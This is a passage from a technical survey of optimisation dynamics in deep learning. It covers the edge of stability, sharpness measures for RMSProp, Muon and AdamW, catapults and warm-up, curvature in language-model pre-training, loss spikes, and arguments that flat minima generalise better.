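This is the largest stable step size for gradient descent at the current weights. The optimiser reaches it without computing the Hessian, because the oscillations add information about curvature to the gradients.

With one eigenvalue at the edge, the averaged path follows

dw/dt = −(2/S)[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is again the variance of the oscillation. The step size setting η does not appear in the factor 2/S. It affects the path only through σ², and a larger η means a stronger penalty on sharpness. At β₂ = 0, for instance, σ² is about η²/4, which matches the displacement of η/2 in the one-weight example.

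Raising η therefore often makes the loss fall more slowly at first. The loss falls faster later, because the path runs through flatter regions, where S is smaller and the optimiser can take larger steps. Cohen and colleagues call this effect acceleration via regularisation. Plain gradient descent does not speed up in this way, because its step size is fixed.

They tested the effect by removing the penalty from the flow while still setting the step size to 2/S. The altered flow lowered the loss faster at first, but then moved into sharper regions, where it had to take smaller steps, and fell behind. Full RMSProp gave the same long-run result when they trained a ResNet on part of CIFAR-10. Because the flows differ only in the penalty, the test shows that steering towards lower curvature speeds up training in these settings. It does not show how much of Adam's speed in practice comes from this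 effect, because the flow leaves out momentum and minibatches.

Full RMSProp has a separate step size sᵢ = η/√vᵢ for each weight. These step sizes depend on the earlier path, but in the experiments they usually approached values that depend only on the current weights. Cohen and colleagues prove that those values minimise

Σᵢ 1/sᵢ + (1/η²) Σᵢ sᵢgᵢ²

among all step sizes that keep training stable, where g is the gradient on the central flow. The first sum favours large steps. For a quadratic whose curvatures of 20 and 1 each belong to a single weight, it would choose steps of 0.1 and 2, the largest stable step for each. Plain gradient descent would have to use at most 0.1 for both.

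Minimising the second sum, Σᵢ sᵢgᵢ², slows training, because this sum is the rate at which the loss would fall without the sharpness penalty. In the experiments, step sizes chosen by the first sum alone would have lowered the loss faster than RMSProp's. RMSProp's step sizes were usually better than the largest stable step of gradient descent, but there were exceptions, especially at small η, where the second sum matters more.

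This analysis assumes that the preconditioner changes slowly, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to fail when β₂ is close to zero. The same problem arises with Muon because it recomputes its rescaling at every step.

### Muon and generalised sharpness

Muon, which Keller Jordan and co-workers introduced in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. The gradient matrix has the singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ, where the singular values in Σ give the gradient's strength along each pair of singular directions. Muon sets all the non-zero singular values to 1 and moves the weights by −ηUVᵀ. In practice, it applies this procedure to a momentum average of the gradients and uses a fast iteration that makes the singular values only roughly equal.

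Without momentum, Muon is closely related to steepest descent under a general norm. Such a method picks the step Δ that minimises

∇LᵀΔ + ‖Δ‖²/(2η)

and the result depends on how one measures the length ‖Δ‖. Euclidean length gives gradient descent. If length means the largest absolute entry, every weight moves by the same amount, against the sign of its gradient. If it means the spectral norm, the largest singular value, the step for a single matrix is −η‖G‖∗UVᵀ, where the nuclear norm ‖G‖∗ is the sum of the singular values. Muon leaves out the factor ‖G‖∗.

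Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, define the generalised sharpness for any norm as the maximum of dᵀHd over directions d with ‖d‖ = 1. This is the ordinary sharpness under the Euclidean norm and the preconditioned sharpness when length is measured in rescaled units. On the quadratic with curvatures 20 and 1 along the axes, the largest-entry norm gives 20 + 1 = 21, because d = (1, 1) has length 1 under that norm. They propose 2/η as the threshold. For methods such as Muon, which leave the size of the gradient out of the step, they first divide the generalised sharpness by that size, which is ‖G‖∗ for a single matrix.

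The average curvature along a step, which Litman used for gradient descent, has a counterpart for any norm. Islamov and colleagues point out that when the loss alternately rises and falls, this counterpart moves around 2/η almost by definition. The maximum curvature over all directions also settles near 2/η, but this is an experimental finding.

They observed this in full-batch training of fully connected networks, convolutional networks and small Transformers, under several norms. With spectral steepest descent, the generalised sharpness ended slightly above 2/η in some runs, while the ordinary sharpness stayed far below 2/η on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. The generalised sharpness is a maximum that is usually too hard to compute exactly, so they used the largest value found from several random starts. This can only underestimate the maximum, so the true values may be further above 2/η.

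Islamov and colleagues also repeated the earlier test of the local quadratic approximation, using spectral descent on a convolutional network. As with gradient descent, runs on the approximation diverged quickly only when they started at the edge of stability. Their proof does not fully explain this. For a quadratic with generalised sharpness S, they prove that every run converges when η is below 2/S, but when η is above 2/S, they prove that runs diverge only for starting points on a particular line.

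### A loss with two thresholds

On a quadratic loss, Euclidean gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point once the step size η exceeds 2/S. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026) prove in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* that this isn't true for any smooth norm that stays non-Euclidean under every linear change of coordinates. For each such norm, gradient descent on some quadratic loss, with some step size above 2/S, still converges from whole regions of starting points.

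Their two-dimensional example uses the norm

‖x‖² = √(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴) + (x₁² + x₂²)/√2

and a Hessian with 5/(2√2) on the diagonal and −1/(2√2) in the other two entries. Relative to squared length, the curvature is 1.5 along (1, −1), which is the generalised sharpness, and 1 along (1, 1). The corresponding thresholds are 4/3 and 2. At η = 1.6, between the two, one step has these effects:

| Direction of the starting point | Factor along that direction | Factor for a small sideways displacement |
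|---|---|---|
| Close to (1, −1) | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| Close to (1, 1) | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Runs that start near (1, −1) diverge, while those that start near (1, 1) converge. Under Euclidean gradient descent, any small component along the sharpest direction would grow until it dominated. Here the step depends non-linearly on the gradient, so that component shrinks near (1, 1). Between the two thresholds, runs converge from roughly a third of starting directions. Zaika and Shumaylov also construct losses with any number of thresholds.

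Muon may not behave this way, because the spectral norm is not smooth. For spectral descent, Zaika and Shumaylov analyse directions that correspond to local maxima of curvature and have full-rank gradients. Such a direction starts to attract nearby runs only at the step size where runs along it begin to diverge, so the mechanism in the two-dimensional example cannot produce a convergent region there. This is consistent with Islamov and colleagues' observation that runs diverge readily.

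### Conflicting measurements of Muon

In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a different conclusion. They trained a tanh network with five hidden layers on a small part of CIFAR-10, using full-batch Muon with momentum μ = 0.9. They wrote Muon's update as a preconditioner times the momentum and measured the preconditioned sharpness. At both step sizes shown, the preconditioned sharpness exceeded (2 + 2μ)/η, or 3.8/η, but training did not diverge. They suspect that Muon's updates align poorly with the sharpest directions, but they did not test this.

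In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained on minibatches, mostly without momentum. They distinguished three signs of the edge of stability: a step leaves the loss unchanged on average (loss balance), the generalised sharpness is at its threshold, and each update exactly reverses the previous one. For gradient descent on a one-dimensional quadratic, all three occur together when the sharpness is 2/η.

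To measure loss balance, let s be the average curvature along the update, divided by ‖G‖∗. Let ρ be the fraction of the available first-order decrease in the loss that a minibatch update achieves on average. The expected change in the loss is then

½η²‖G‖∗(s − 2ρ/η)

so the loss balances at s = 2ρ/η. With the full batch, ρ = 1.

Chen and colleagues trained a model with 130 million parameters at four learning rates. In every run, s approached 2ρ/η and stayed close to it. The generalised sharpness, divided by ‖G‖∗, was much larger and approached 2/η only later. Successive updates were nearly perpendicular, with median cosines between −0.048 and −0.032, whereas an exact reversal would give −1. Models with 1 billion parameters also trained near loss balance without exact reversals. Two effects on the loss nearly cancel in each step, but the small difference between them can still lower the loss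 over thousands of steps.

Minibatch noise accounts for some of the weak alignment, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. With larger batches, successive updates pointed in more nearly opposite directions. With a momentum of 0.95, the median cosine between successive updates was 0.712, although the loss remained near balance.

Even without noise, a step that lowers the loss can be followed by an exact reversal. On a quadratic with curvature 1 in every direction, a Muon step subtracts η from each of the gradient's singular values. If three singular values all equal 0.8η, they all change sign and the next update exactly reverses the first. If they are 0.1η, 1.1η and 1.2η, only the smallest changes sign, and the cosine between the two updates is ⅓. In both cases s is 1.25/η, which is below 2/η, so the first step lowers the loss.

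Chen and colleagues also doubled Muon's learning rate partway through training models with 22 million and 130 million parameters. The next steps raised the loss on average, but training later returned towards loss balance. The runs with the doubled rate finished with a lower validation loss than runs that kept or halved the rate. The loss-balance point therefore did not limit the useful step size in these models.

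### How the definitions differ

The three measures of curvature use different definitions of the worst direction:

| Measure | Directions considered | Level during Muon training |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature along the update | Only the update | Near 2ρ/η (Chen and colleagues) |
| Generalised sharpness divided by ‖G‖∗ | All, with length given by the spectral norm | Near or slightly above 2/η (Islamov and colleagues) |
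| Preconditioned sharpness | All, with length given by the current preconditioner | Above (2 + 2μ)/η (Čović and colleagues) |

For full-batch Muon without momentum, each measure is at least as large as the one in the row above it at any given point. The generalised sharpness covers other directions as well as that of the update. The preconditioned sharpness divides the same dᵀHd by the squared length of d under the preconditioner, which is at most ‖G‖∗ when d has a spectral norm of 1. So when the generalised sharpness is slightly above 2/η, the preconditioned sharpness is at least as high. This explains part of the disagreement, though the momentum in Čović and colleagues' runs prevents an exact comparison.

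The gap can be very large. One example is the loss ½(x₁² + x₂²) with a method that moves each weight by η = 0.1 against the sign of its gradient, which gives a threshold of 2/η = 20. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.01, the implied preconditioner divides each gradient by its own size, so the rescaled curvatures are 1 and 100. If this preconditioner stayed fixed, x₂ would diverge, but it changes at every step, so x₂ only jumps between 0.01 and −0.09. The generalised sharpness divided by the size of the gradient is 2/1.01 ≈ 1.98, well below the threshold, and the first step lowers the loss.

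This method is RMSProp with β₂ = 0. Islamov and colleagues found that the preconditioned sharpness criterion also fails for it in neural networks, probably for the same reason.

### A common scale for optimisers

Preconditioned sharpness also gives inconsistent results for other optimisers. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a tanh network on CIFAR-10 with 13 full-batch methods and divided the preconditioned sharpness by each method's theoretical threshold. During the part of training near the edge, the median ratio, χ, ranged from 0.79 to 21.07. The highest value came from AdaGrad, which divides each gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. For Adam, χ was 0.96 overall, while for plain gradient descent it rose from 0.90 to 1.62 as the step size increased.

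They propose to compare optimisers by the curvature along the actual update instead. For a step −ηu, the gradient predicts that the loss will fall by η∇Lᵀu. Their measure, ζ, is the fraction of this predicted fall that curvature cancels:

ζ = 1 + ΔL/(η∇Lᵀu)

where ΔL is the actual change in the loss. At ζ = 1 the loss stays the same. Computing ζ takes only two loss values, the gradient and the update, with no need for the Hessian. The median ζ was at most about 1 for every method they tested.

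This agreement is weaker evidence for a shared stability limit than it may seem. The formula gives a ζ close to 1 whenever the loss changes much less than the gradient predicts, whatever the reason. ζ also does not show whether the optimiser would diverge on a local quadratic approximation, which a stability threshold is meant to predict. With momentum, an update can point uphill, which makes ζ hard to interpret.

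Comparing ζ with χ is more informative. When a method has no momentum and the Hessian hardly changes during a step, ζ/χ is the curvature along the update as a fraction of the preconditioned sharpness. If ζ were about 1 when AdaGrad's χ was at its highest, 21.07, this fraction would be only about 5%. AdaGrad's updates would then largely avoid the sharpest direction, the kind of misalignment that Čović and colleagues suspect in Muon.

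## Setting the step size: catapults, warm-up and large language models

In the runs described so far, the sharpness rose until it reached the limit set by the step size. Training can also start above that limit if the step size is too large for the initial weights. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) showed in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* that such a run can move to a flatter region instead of diverging. They called this the catapult effect.

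### The catapult in a two-layer linear network

Their simplest model is a linear network with one hidden layer of n units, trained on a single example whose input is 1 and whose label is 0. The output is f = (u·v)/√n, where u and v are the weights into and out of the hidden layer, and the loss is ½f². The Gauss-Newton matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, which equals the sharpness wherever f is zero. A step of gradient descent changes the two quantities by exactly

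fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n)fₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4)

In a wide network, the terms containing f²/n are tiny at first, so λ stays near its initial value λ₀ and each step multiplies f by about 1 − ηλ₀. If η is above 2/λ₀, f grows in magnitude. After on the order of log n steps, f² is comparable to n and λ begins to change. As long as ηλ is below 4, the last bracket is negative and λ falls. Once λ is below 2/η, f shrinks and the loss converges to zero. If η is above 4/λ₀, the bracket is positive, λ grows along with f, and the run diverges.

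With n = 1,000, λ₀ = 2 and an initial output of 1, the catapult range is from η = 1 to η = 2. At η = 1.5 the threshold 2/η is 1.33, and the equations give:

| Step | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 99 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 37 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.14 |

The run ends at λ ≈ 0.12, about a tenth of the threshold. The burst happens only once, as in the two-weight model, and the upper limit of 4/λ₀ matches the boundary found near that model's minima.

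Lewkowycz and colleagues tested these predictions on wide ReLU networks trained with the squared error, including a fully connected network on MNIST and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. At step sizes above 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is now the top eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel at the start, the loss rose for fewer than ten steps and the eigenvalue settled below 2/η. ReLU networks could train beyond the predicted upper limit, at step sizes up to about 12/λ₀, perhaps because ReLU units reduce curvature in a second way. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) extends the effect to deep linear classifiers with the logistic and exponential losses, under conditions on how separable the data are.

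The initial curvature is therefore an unreliable guide to the largest usable step size, and the limit it implies can also be too high. In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) trained several networks that started with a sharpness below 2/η but still diverged, because their sharpness rose steeply within the first hundred steps.

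### Warm-up

Most training runs begin with a warm-up, in which the step size grows linearly from zero to a target value. Gilmer and colleagues attribute the benefit to the way curvature responds to the step size. A step far above the stability limit makes training diverge, but one slightly above it causes a brief instability that moves the weights to a flatter region. A gradual increase can therefore reduce the sharpness in small stages. If the curvature were fixed, warm-up would be pointless, because a target step that is stable at the end of the warm-up would also have been stable at the start.

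They demonstrated this with a wide ResNet without batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum SGD. At a step size of 0.1 it diverged within three steps. When they raised the step size to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, the sharpness fell steadily and the run succeeded. In other networks, too, the sharpness stayed close to 2/η for much of the warm-up, and it did so for warm-ups of different lengths. Changing the schedule changed the sharpness, so this is causal evidence that the step size drives the curvature down. (Momentum shifts the exact threshold, so the agreement with 2/η is only approximate.)

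Starting from flatter initial weights has a similar effect. MetaInit, a method that searches for such weights, let the same ResNet train at a step size of 0.1 without warm-up and reached 97.1% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for ordinary initial weights with warm-up. For a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation on ImageNet, warm-up matched the best of three specialised initialisation methods, at 76.2%. In a DenseNet, the difference in sharpness between a specialised initialisation and warm-up with gradient clipping vanished after a few steps. Warm-up alone was not always enough. A six-layer Transformer without layer normalisation had an initial gradient length of around 10²⁰, and it trained only after Gilmer and colleagues also shrank its initial weights to a quarter of their original size.

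High curvature also limits the benefit of large batches, which reduce the number of training steps mainly when the step size can grow with the batch size. For a low-curvature version of the wide ResNet, the best step size rose almost in proportion to the batch size. In a version with enlarged initial weights, the best step size stayed near 0.003, which was almost always the largest value at which training did not diverge, and larger batches hardly reduced the number of steps.

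In *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2024) found that warm-up takes two forms, depending on how the sharpness would change by itself. If it tends to rise, it soon reaches the falling limit 2/η, and training goes through a series of small catapults until the warm-up ends. If it tends to fall, as it does early in training in many networks with standard initial weights, catapults are rare. A long warm-up may then avoid them and give the sharpness time to fall.

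In grids of training runs with wide ResNets, the target step size largely determined test accuracy. Warm-up length mattered mainly because longer warm-ups allowed larger targets. Networks that started in a flat region reached their best accuracy without warm-up, although warm-up widened the range of targets that worked well.

Adam benefits more from warm-up. Its first step sizes depend on a single gradient with many entries close to zero, so the preconditioned sharpness starts very high. In one full-batch run it began at around a million, while the threshold at the target step size of 0.001 was 38,000. The catapult that follows can produce large gradients that stay in Adam's running average v and keep the steps small long afterwards.

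An older explanation is that the early values of v are unreliable because they rest on too few examples. The full-batch runs count against this, since they have no sampling noise. Kalra and Barkeshli also propose a simple remedy, setting v to the square of the first gradient before training starts. This is equivalent to multiplying Adam's step size by √(1 − β₂ᵗ) at step t. With β₂ = 0.999, the factor rises from 0.03 at the first step to 0.8 after 1,000 steps, so it acts as a built-in warm-up. The change let networks train at larger step sizes and improved results across their datasets. Starting v at random values of the same overall size also helped, which suggests that the size of v matters more than its accuracy.

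*Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) derives warm-up without catapults. It assumes that the curvature is at most a constant plus a multiple of the gap between the current loss and its minimum, and finds that common networks satisfy this early in training. The safe step size is then smallest at the start and grows as the loss falls. A schedule based on this rule, with one adjustable number, could match a tuned linear warm-up on language and vision models. The argument suits networks whose sharpness falls by itself, but it does not explain why the sharpness followed 2/η for warm-ups of different lengths in the runs of Gilmer and colleagues.

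### Step sizes set from measured curvature

An alternative to a fixed schedule is to measure the curvature during training and choose each step to suit it. *Stepping on the Edge* (Roulet, Agarwala et al., 2024) examined two classical rules of this kind. A line search shortens a trial step until the loss falls sufficiently. A greedy rule chooses the step size that minimises the second-order approximation of the loss along the update. For gradient descent, this gives η = ‖∇L‖²/(∇LᵀH∇L), the reciprocal of the curvature along the gradient.

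Both rules worked well on linear models, but in full-batch training of neural networks a tuned constant step size overtook them. In a typical run, the rules reduced the step size a thousandfold while the sharpness kept rising, and the product of step size and sharpness stayed just below 2. The gradient grew less than tenfold, far too little to compensate for the smaller step size.

Cohen and colleagues had seen the same slowdown with the rule η = 1/sharpness. The rate at which the steps shrink follows from the equations of self-stabilisation. If a rule keeps η at 2(1 − ε)/S, where S is the sharpness and ε is small, the oscillation dies out. S then rises by ηα per step, where α is the rate of progressive sharpening, so S² rises by about 4α per step. If α stays constant, the step size after t steps is proportional to 1/√t and never levels off. Each step may be the best available at the time,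 but it moves the weights to a region where the next step has to be shorter.

Roulet and colleagues therefore doubled the greedy step, which gives the largest step that would not raise the loss under the second-order approximation. They called the method Curvature Dynamics Aware Tuning (CDAT). Doubling the greedy step would be a mistake on a quadratic loss, but in full-batch training of neural networks, CDAT generally matched or beat a tuned constant step size. The step size grew early in training, much like a warm-up, and the sharpness stopped rising. Multiplying the greedy step by 2.5 instead of 2 usually made training diverge.

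With minibatches, CDAT lost much of this advantage and could fall behind ordinary schedules. One reason is that a single minibatch can over- or underestimate the curvature of the full loss. The best multiple of the greedy step was smaller for smaller batches, and at some batch sizes the plain greedy rule did better. Another reason is that minibatch training sharpens less, so CDAT has less sharpening to prevent. A third likely reason is that ordinary schedules shorten the steps towards the end of training even if the curvature does not require it, while CDAT keeps targeting the edge of stability.

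### Decay and the river valley

The warm-up–stable–decay schedule, now common for language models, holds the step size constant after warm-up and reduces it rapidly at the end. The loss stays higher during the constant phase than under a gradually decaying schedule, then drops sharply during the final decay and often ends up lower. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by comparing the loss to a steep valley with a river flowing gently downhill along its floor. Large steps move the weights quickly along the river, but minibatch noise keeps pushing them up the valley's sides.

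A loss with two weights, L = 5x² − 0.1y, shows the effect. Add noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the slope along x. The position across the valley then fluctuates, and in the long run it adds an average of 100η/(4 − 20η) to the loss. Each step also lowers the loss along the river by 0.01η. Starting on the river at a loss of zero, the average losses are:

| Step size | After 1,000 steps | After 1,200 steps |
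|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 0.163 | 0.143 |
| 0.001 throughout | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| 0.01, then 0.001 from step 1,000 | 0.163 | −0.073 |

After 1,000 steps, the run with small steps has the lower loss, although the run with large steps has moved ten times as far down the river. Reducing the step size in the second run removes most of the fluctuation within 200 steps, and its loss then reflects that progress.

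Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for many steep directions around a straight river. The extra loss is proportional to the step size, and progress along the river is proportional to the sum of the step sizes. Their theorems assume step sizes well below the stability limit, where only noise causes oscillation. At the edge of stability, curvature also sustains the oscillation, so the central flow predicts that cutting the step size will produce a similar drop in loss even without noise.

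To look for the valley in a real model, they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and evaluated the loss along straight lines between checkpoints. The loss dipped and rose again between two checkpoints from the constant phase, but fell smoothly from the start to the end of a decay phase. Both shapes fit the river-valley picture, although a single line cannot show how many directions the valley floor has. They also tried resuming training from the end of a decay phase instead of returning to the checkpoint before it. For the same amount of computation, this gave a lower loss on new text in models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, as expected if decay also makes some progress along the river.

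They suggest that the hillsides come from uncertainty in language itself. In a toy model that predicts a person's name from their city, with separate weights for each city, the curvatures belonging to one city add up to

1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

at the minimum, where pⱼ is the frequency of name j there. If one name has a frequency of 99% and another 1%, the sum is 0.02, and if ten names are equally common it is 0.9. Predictable continuations thus correspond to flat directions and open-ended ones to steep directions. In this toy model, the constant phase learned the former and the decay phase refined the latter.

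### Critical sharpness

Testing these ideas in large language models requires a measure of curvature that takes little computation. Kalra and Barkeshli had used a search over step sizes to choose where a warm-up should start. Kalra and colleagues turn this search into a measure for the whole of training. The critical step size η_c is the smallest step along the optimiser's current update direction that would raise the loss, and the critical sharpness is 2/η_c. They find it as follows:

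1. Evaluate the loss at the current weights and after a trial step.
2. If the trial step lowered the loss, keep doubling it until the loss rises above its current value. If it raised the loss, keep halving it until the loss falls below that value. The critical step size lies between the last two trials.
3. Try the midpoint of this interval, keep the half that contains the critical step size, and repeat until the ends differ by less than one part in 16.
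4. Take the middle of the final interval as η_c, and use it as the first trial the next time.

Since η_c usually changes little between training steps, the search needs only about five or six forward passes. A forward pass evaluates the loss without computing a gradient, so the search works with fast routines that don't support second derivatives.

On a quadratic loss, the critical sharpness of gradient descent equals its directional sharpness,

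Σᵢ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ²

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and cᵢ is the gradient's component along eigenvector i. This weighted average equals the sharpness only if the whole gradient lies along the top eigenvector. With curvatures of 20 and 1, it is 18.1 if the sharp direction accounts for 90% of the gradient's squared length and 2.9 if it accounts for 10%. Adam without momentum obeys the same formula in its rescaled units.

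In a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with the full batch, the sharpness rose gradually, but the critical sharpness hardly changed until the run neared the edge of stability, then jumped to 2/η. With smaller batches, both rose gradually from the start. The sharpness can therefore change even while the critical sharpness stays flat. At the edge of stability, the critical sharpness oscillated more closely around 2/η than the sharpness did.

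### Curvature in language models trained with AdamW

Kalra and colleagues next trained Transformers with about 100 million parameters on web text, using a warm-up–stable–decay schedule with three different peak step sizes. The optimiser was AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights. With a decay strength γ, its full-batch threshold for the preconditioned sharpness is

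(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

At typical settings, γ barely changes the threshold. With η = 0.001, γ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, it lowers the threshold from 38,000 to 37,998. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warm-up, stayed at the threshold while the step size was constant, and rose again during decay. The critical sharpness followed the same pattern at lower values, since the updates also point along flatter directions.

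They then measured the critical sharpness of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout its training. The critical sharpness fell quickly at the start, then rose through the rest of pre-training on 4 trillion tokens of web text. It rose again during mid-training, a shorter stage on 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected data.

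This rise does not show that OLMo-2 trained at the edge of stability, because the falling step size was also raising the threshold. The pre-training schedule was designed to cut the step size to a tenth of its peak over 5 trillion tokens but stopped at 4 trillion. On a cosine curve, the step size at that point is about 19% of its peak, which makes the threshold about five times higher. The sharpness could have grown considerably and still stayed below the threshold.

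The measurements also used batches about 60 times smaller than in training, which alters the threshold. The original optimiser's running averages were unavailable, so Kalra and colleagues rebuilt them over 100 steps with the weights held fixed. These approximations make the absolute level hard to interpret, but they are less likely to have produced a steady rise.

A related measure helps with choosing training data. Training a general model further on mathematics can make it lose other abilities, so developers often mix in some of the original data. Kalra and colleagues computed updates from mixtures of web text and mathematics and found the smallest step along each update that raised the loss on some other set of text. They call two divided by this step the relative critical sharpness. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, this measure was about ten times higher for web text than for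 the other tasks, so even a small step would have harmed performance on web text. As the share of web text approached 100%, mathematics and other specialised tasks limited the step size instead. The measure was equal for web text and the specialised tasks when web text made up about 70% of the mixture, which allowed the largest step without harming any of the tasks.

To test this, they trained the OLMo-2 checkpoint on 1 billion tokens with different mixtures and step sizes. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved most with little web text and large steps. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, held up best with more web text or smaller steps. The best compromise was about 60% web text and a step size of 0.00003. That is close to the predicted 70%, but the result comes from one model and two benchmarks. The prediction also concerns a single step,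 whereas the training took 16,000 steps.

### The edge of convexity and the edge of stability

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) address the question that the OLMo-2 measurements leave open. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 AdamW runs of models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its second-order approximation, fixed the preconditioner, and continued training on the approximation with minibatches.

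The approximation fails for two reasons. The first is negative curvature, which makes it diverge at any step size, though a smaller step delays this. After warm-up, the most negative eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian was generally less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Cai and colleagues call this state the edge of convexity and observed it throughout their experiments. It is not a limit in the way the edge of stability is, since it requires only that some negative curvature exists and is relatively small. The Hessian of a single minibatch has, on average, a lower smallest eigenvalue than that of the full loss, so they estimated the eigenvalue from many minibatches.

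To isolate the second cause, excessive positive curvature, they added just enough curvature in every direction to cancel the most negative eigenvalue. They repeated the simulation over a range of step sizes with the same sequence of minibatches. At most checkpoints taken while the step size was constant, the simulated run stayed bounded at the actual step size and diverged at a slightly larger one. In one example, it was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual step size and diverged at 1.2 times. This is more direct evidence of the edge of stability than rising curvature is, because the simulations test the limit itself and include the effect of minibatch sampling. The added curvature should make the estimated limit slightly too low, and the simulations could miss very slow divergence because their length was fixed.

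Training was not always at the edge. With a small model, signs of the edge appeared during more of the run at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 than at 256, and below a certain batch size the simulations remained stable after the early phase at every step size tested. Across five datasets, this threshold tended to be larger where training could also use larger batches without a noticeably worse final loss.

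Decaying the step size often took training away from the edge. After a moderate cut, the limit on the step size could fall until the run was at the edge again, but after a large enough cut the run did not return to the edge during the rest of training. The gap between the step size and the limit also widened under a gradual cosine decay like the one used for OLMo-2. Curvature can therefore rise steadily late in training even after a run has left the edge.

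Very large step sizes produced a third regime. At a peak step size of 0.04, the estimated limit was only about a tenth of the actual step size on average. Training can therefore continue far beyond the limit of the quadratic approximation, though in these models it ended with a higher loss.

### Loss spikes

The loss sometimes jumps suddenly during language-model training. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) attributes such loss spikes in Adam to its preconditioner, because shrinking gradients can make training unstable even if the Hessian has not changed.

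Crossing the stability threshold does not always cause a spike, because the update may be small along the unstable direction. The paper proposes the rescaled curvature along the gradient as a better warning sign, because to second order it determines whether a step raises the loss. In one run with Adam, the preconditioned sharpness exceeded the threshold at ten time steps, and there were seven spikes. A single run is not enough to establish how reliable either sign is.

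Ramasinghe and colleagues tried to prevent spikes with what they call architecture warm-up, which keeps the curvature low early in training and then lets it grow in a controlled way. They trained language models on web text at a range of peak step sizes. As the peak increased, the curvature of the unmodified models rose and their training became unstable, while the models with architecture warm-up kept converging without spikes. This evidence comes from an intervention, but changing the architecture may have affected more than the curvature.

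Another common safeguard, gradient clipping, shortens any update whose gradient exceeds a set length, which limits the steps in sharp regions. Gilmer and colleagues show that it can easily distort a comparison. A published DenseNet baseline clipped gradients to a length of 1, but their typical length in mid-training was around 5, so clipping reduced nearly every step to about a fifth of its size. Raising the limit to 6 increased the baseline's accuracy from 93.97% to 94.65%, close to the 94.85% achieved with the initialisation method it was being compared with.

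## Whether flat solutions generalise better

Curvature limits the step size that training can use. An older claim is that it also affects how well the finished network works on new data. According to the flat-minima hypothesis, solutions in flat regions of the loss have a smaller generalisation gap, the difference between performance on the training data and on new data, than equally well-fitted solutions in sharp regions. The hypothesis combines four claims, each of which could be false even if the ones before it are true:

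- Some measure of flatness describes the learned function and not just the weights that represent it.
- That measure correlates with the generalisation gap.
- Flatness causes the smaller gap.
- Optimisers find solutions that generalise well because they find flat ones.

### Reasons to expect a link

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima generalise better. They called a minimum flat if the error stays almost the same throughout a large connected region of weights around it, a definition that Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) discuss in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. The supporting argument is based on description length, the number of bits needed to write down a model. Models with short descriptions tend to generalise better, and a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe because its weights can be less precise. Along a direction with curvature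 *a*, a weight can be wrong by √(2ε/*a*) before the loss rises by ε. If the curvature is a hundred times higher, the weight needs ten times the precision, or about 3.3 more bits.

PAC-Bayes theory gives a reason in the form of a bound on the test loss. Choose a reference point w₀ before seeing the data, train the network to weights w, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, one standard bound for n training examples is

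average test loss ≤ average training loss + √[(‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and both averages are over the noise. Near a minimum, the noise raises the average training loss by about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. A flat minimum therefore tolerates a larger σ, which shrinks the last term. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and weights at distance 10 from w₀, that term is 0.22 at σ = 0.1 but 2.24 at σ = 0.01. As the loss cannot exceed 1, a bound above 2 guarantees nothing. (Strictly, one must also fix σ in advance or add a small term to the bound.)

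This bound gives only limited support to the idea that flat solutions generalise better. It applies to the noisy network, not the trained one, and it involves the trace and the distance from w₀ instead of the largest eigenvalue. An upper bound can also be far above the true error. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) note in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that almost all existing bounds were too loose to be informative about deep networks.

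### The large-batch experiments

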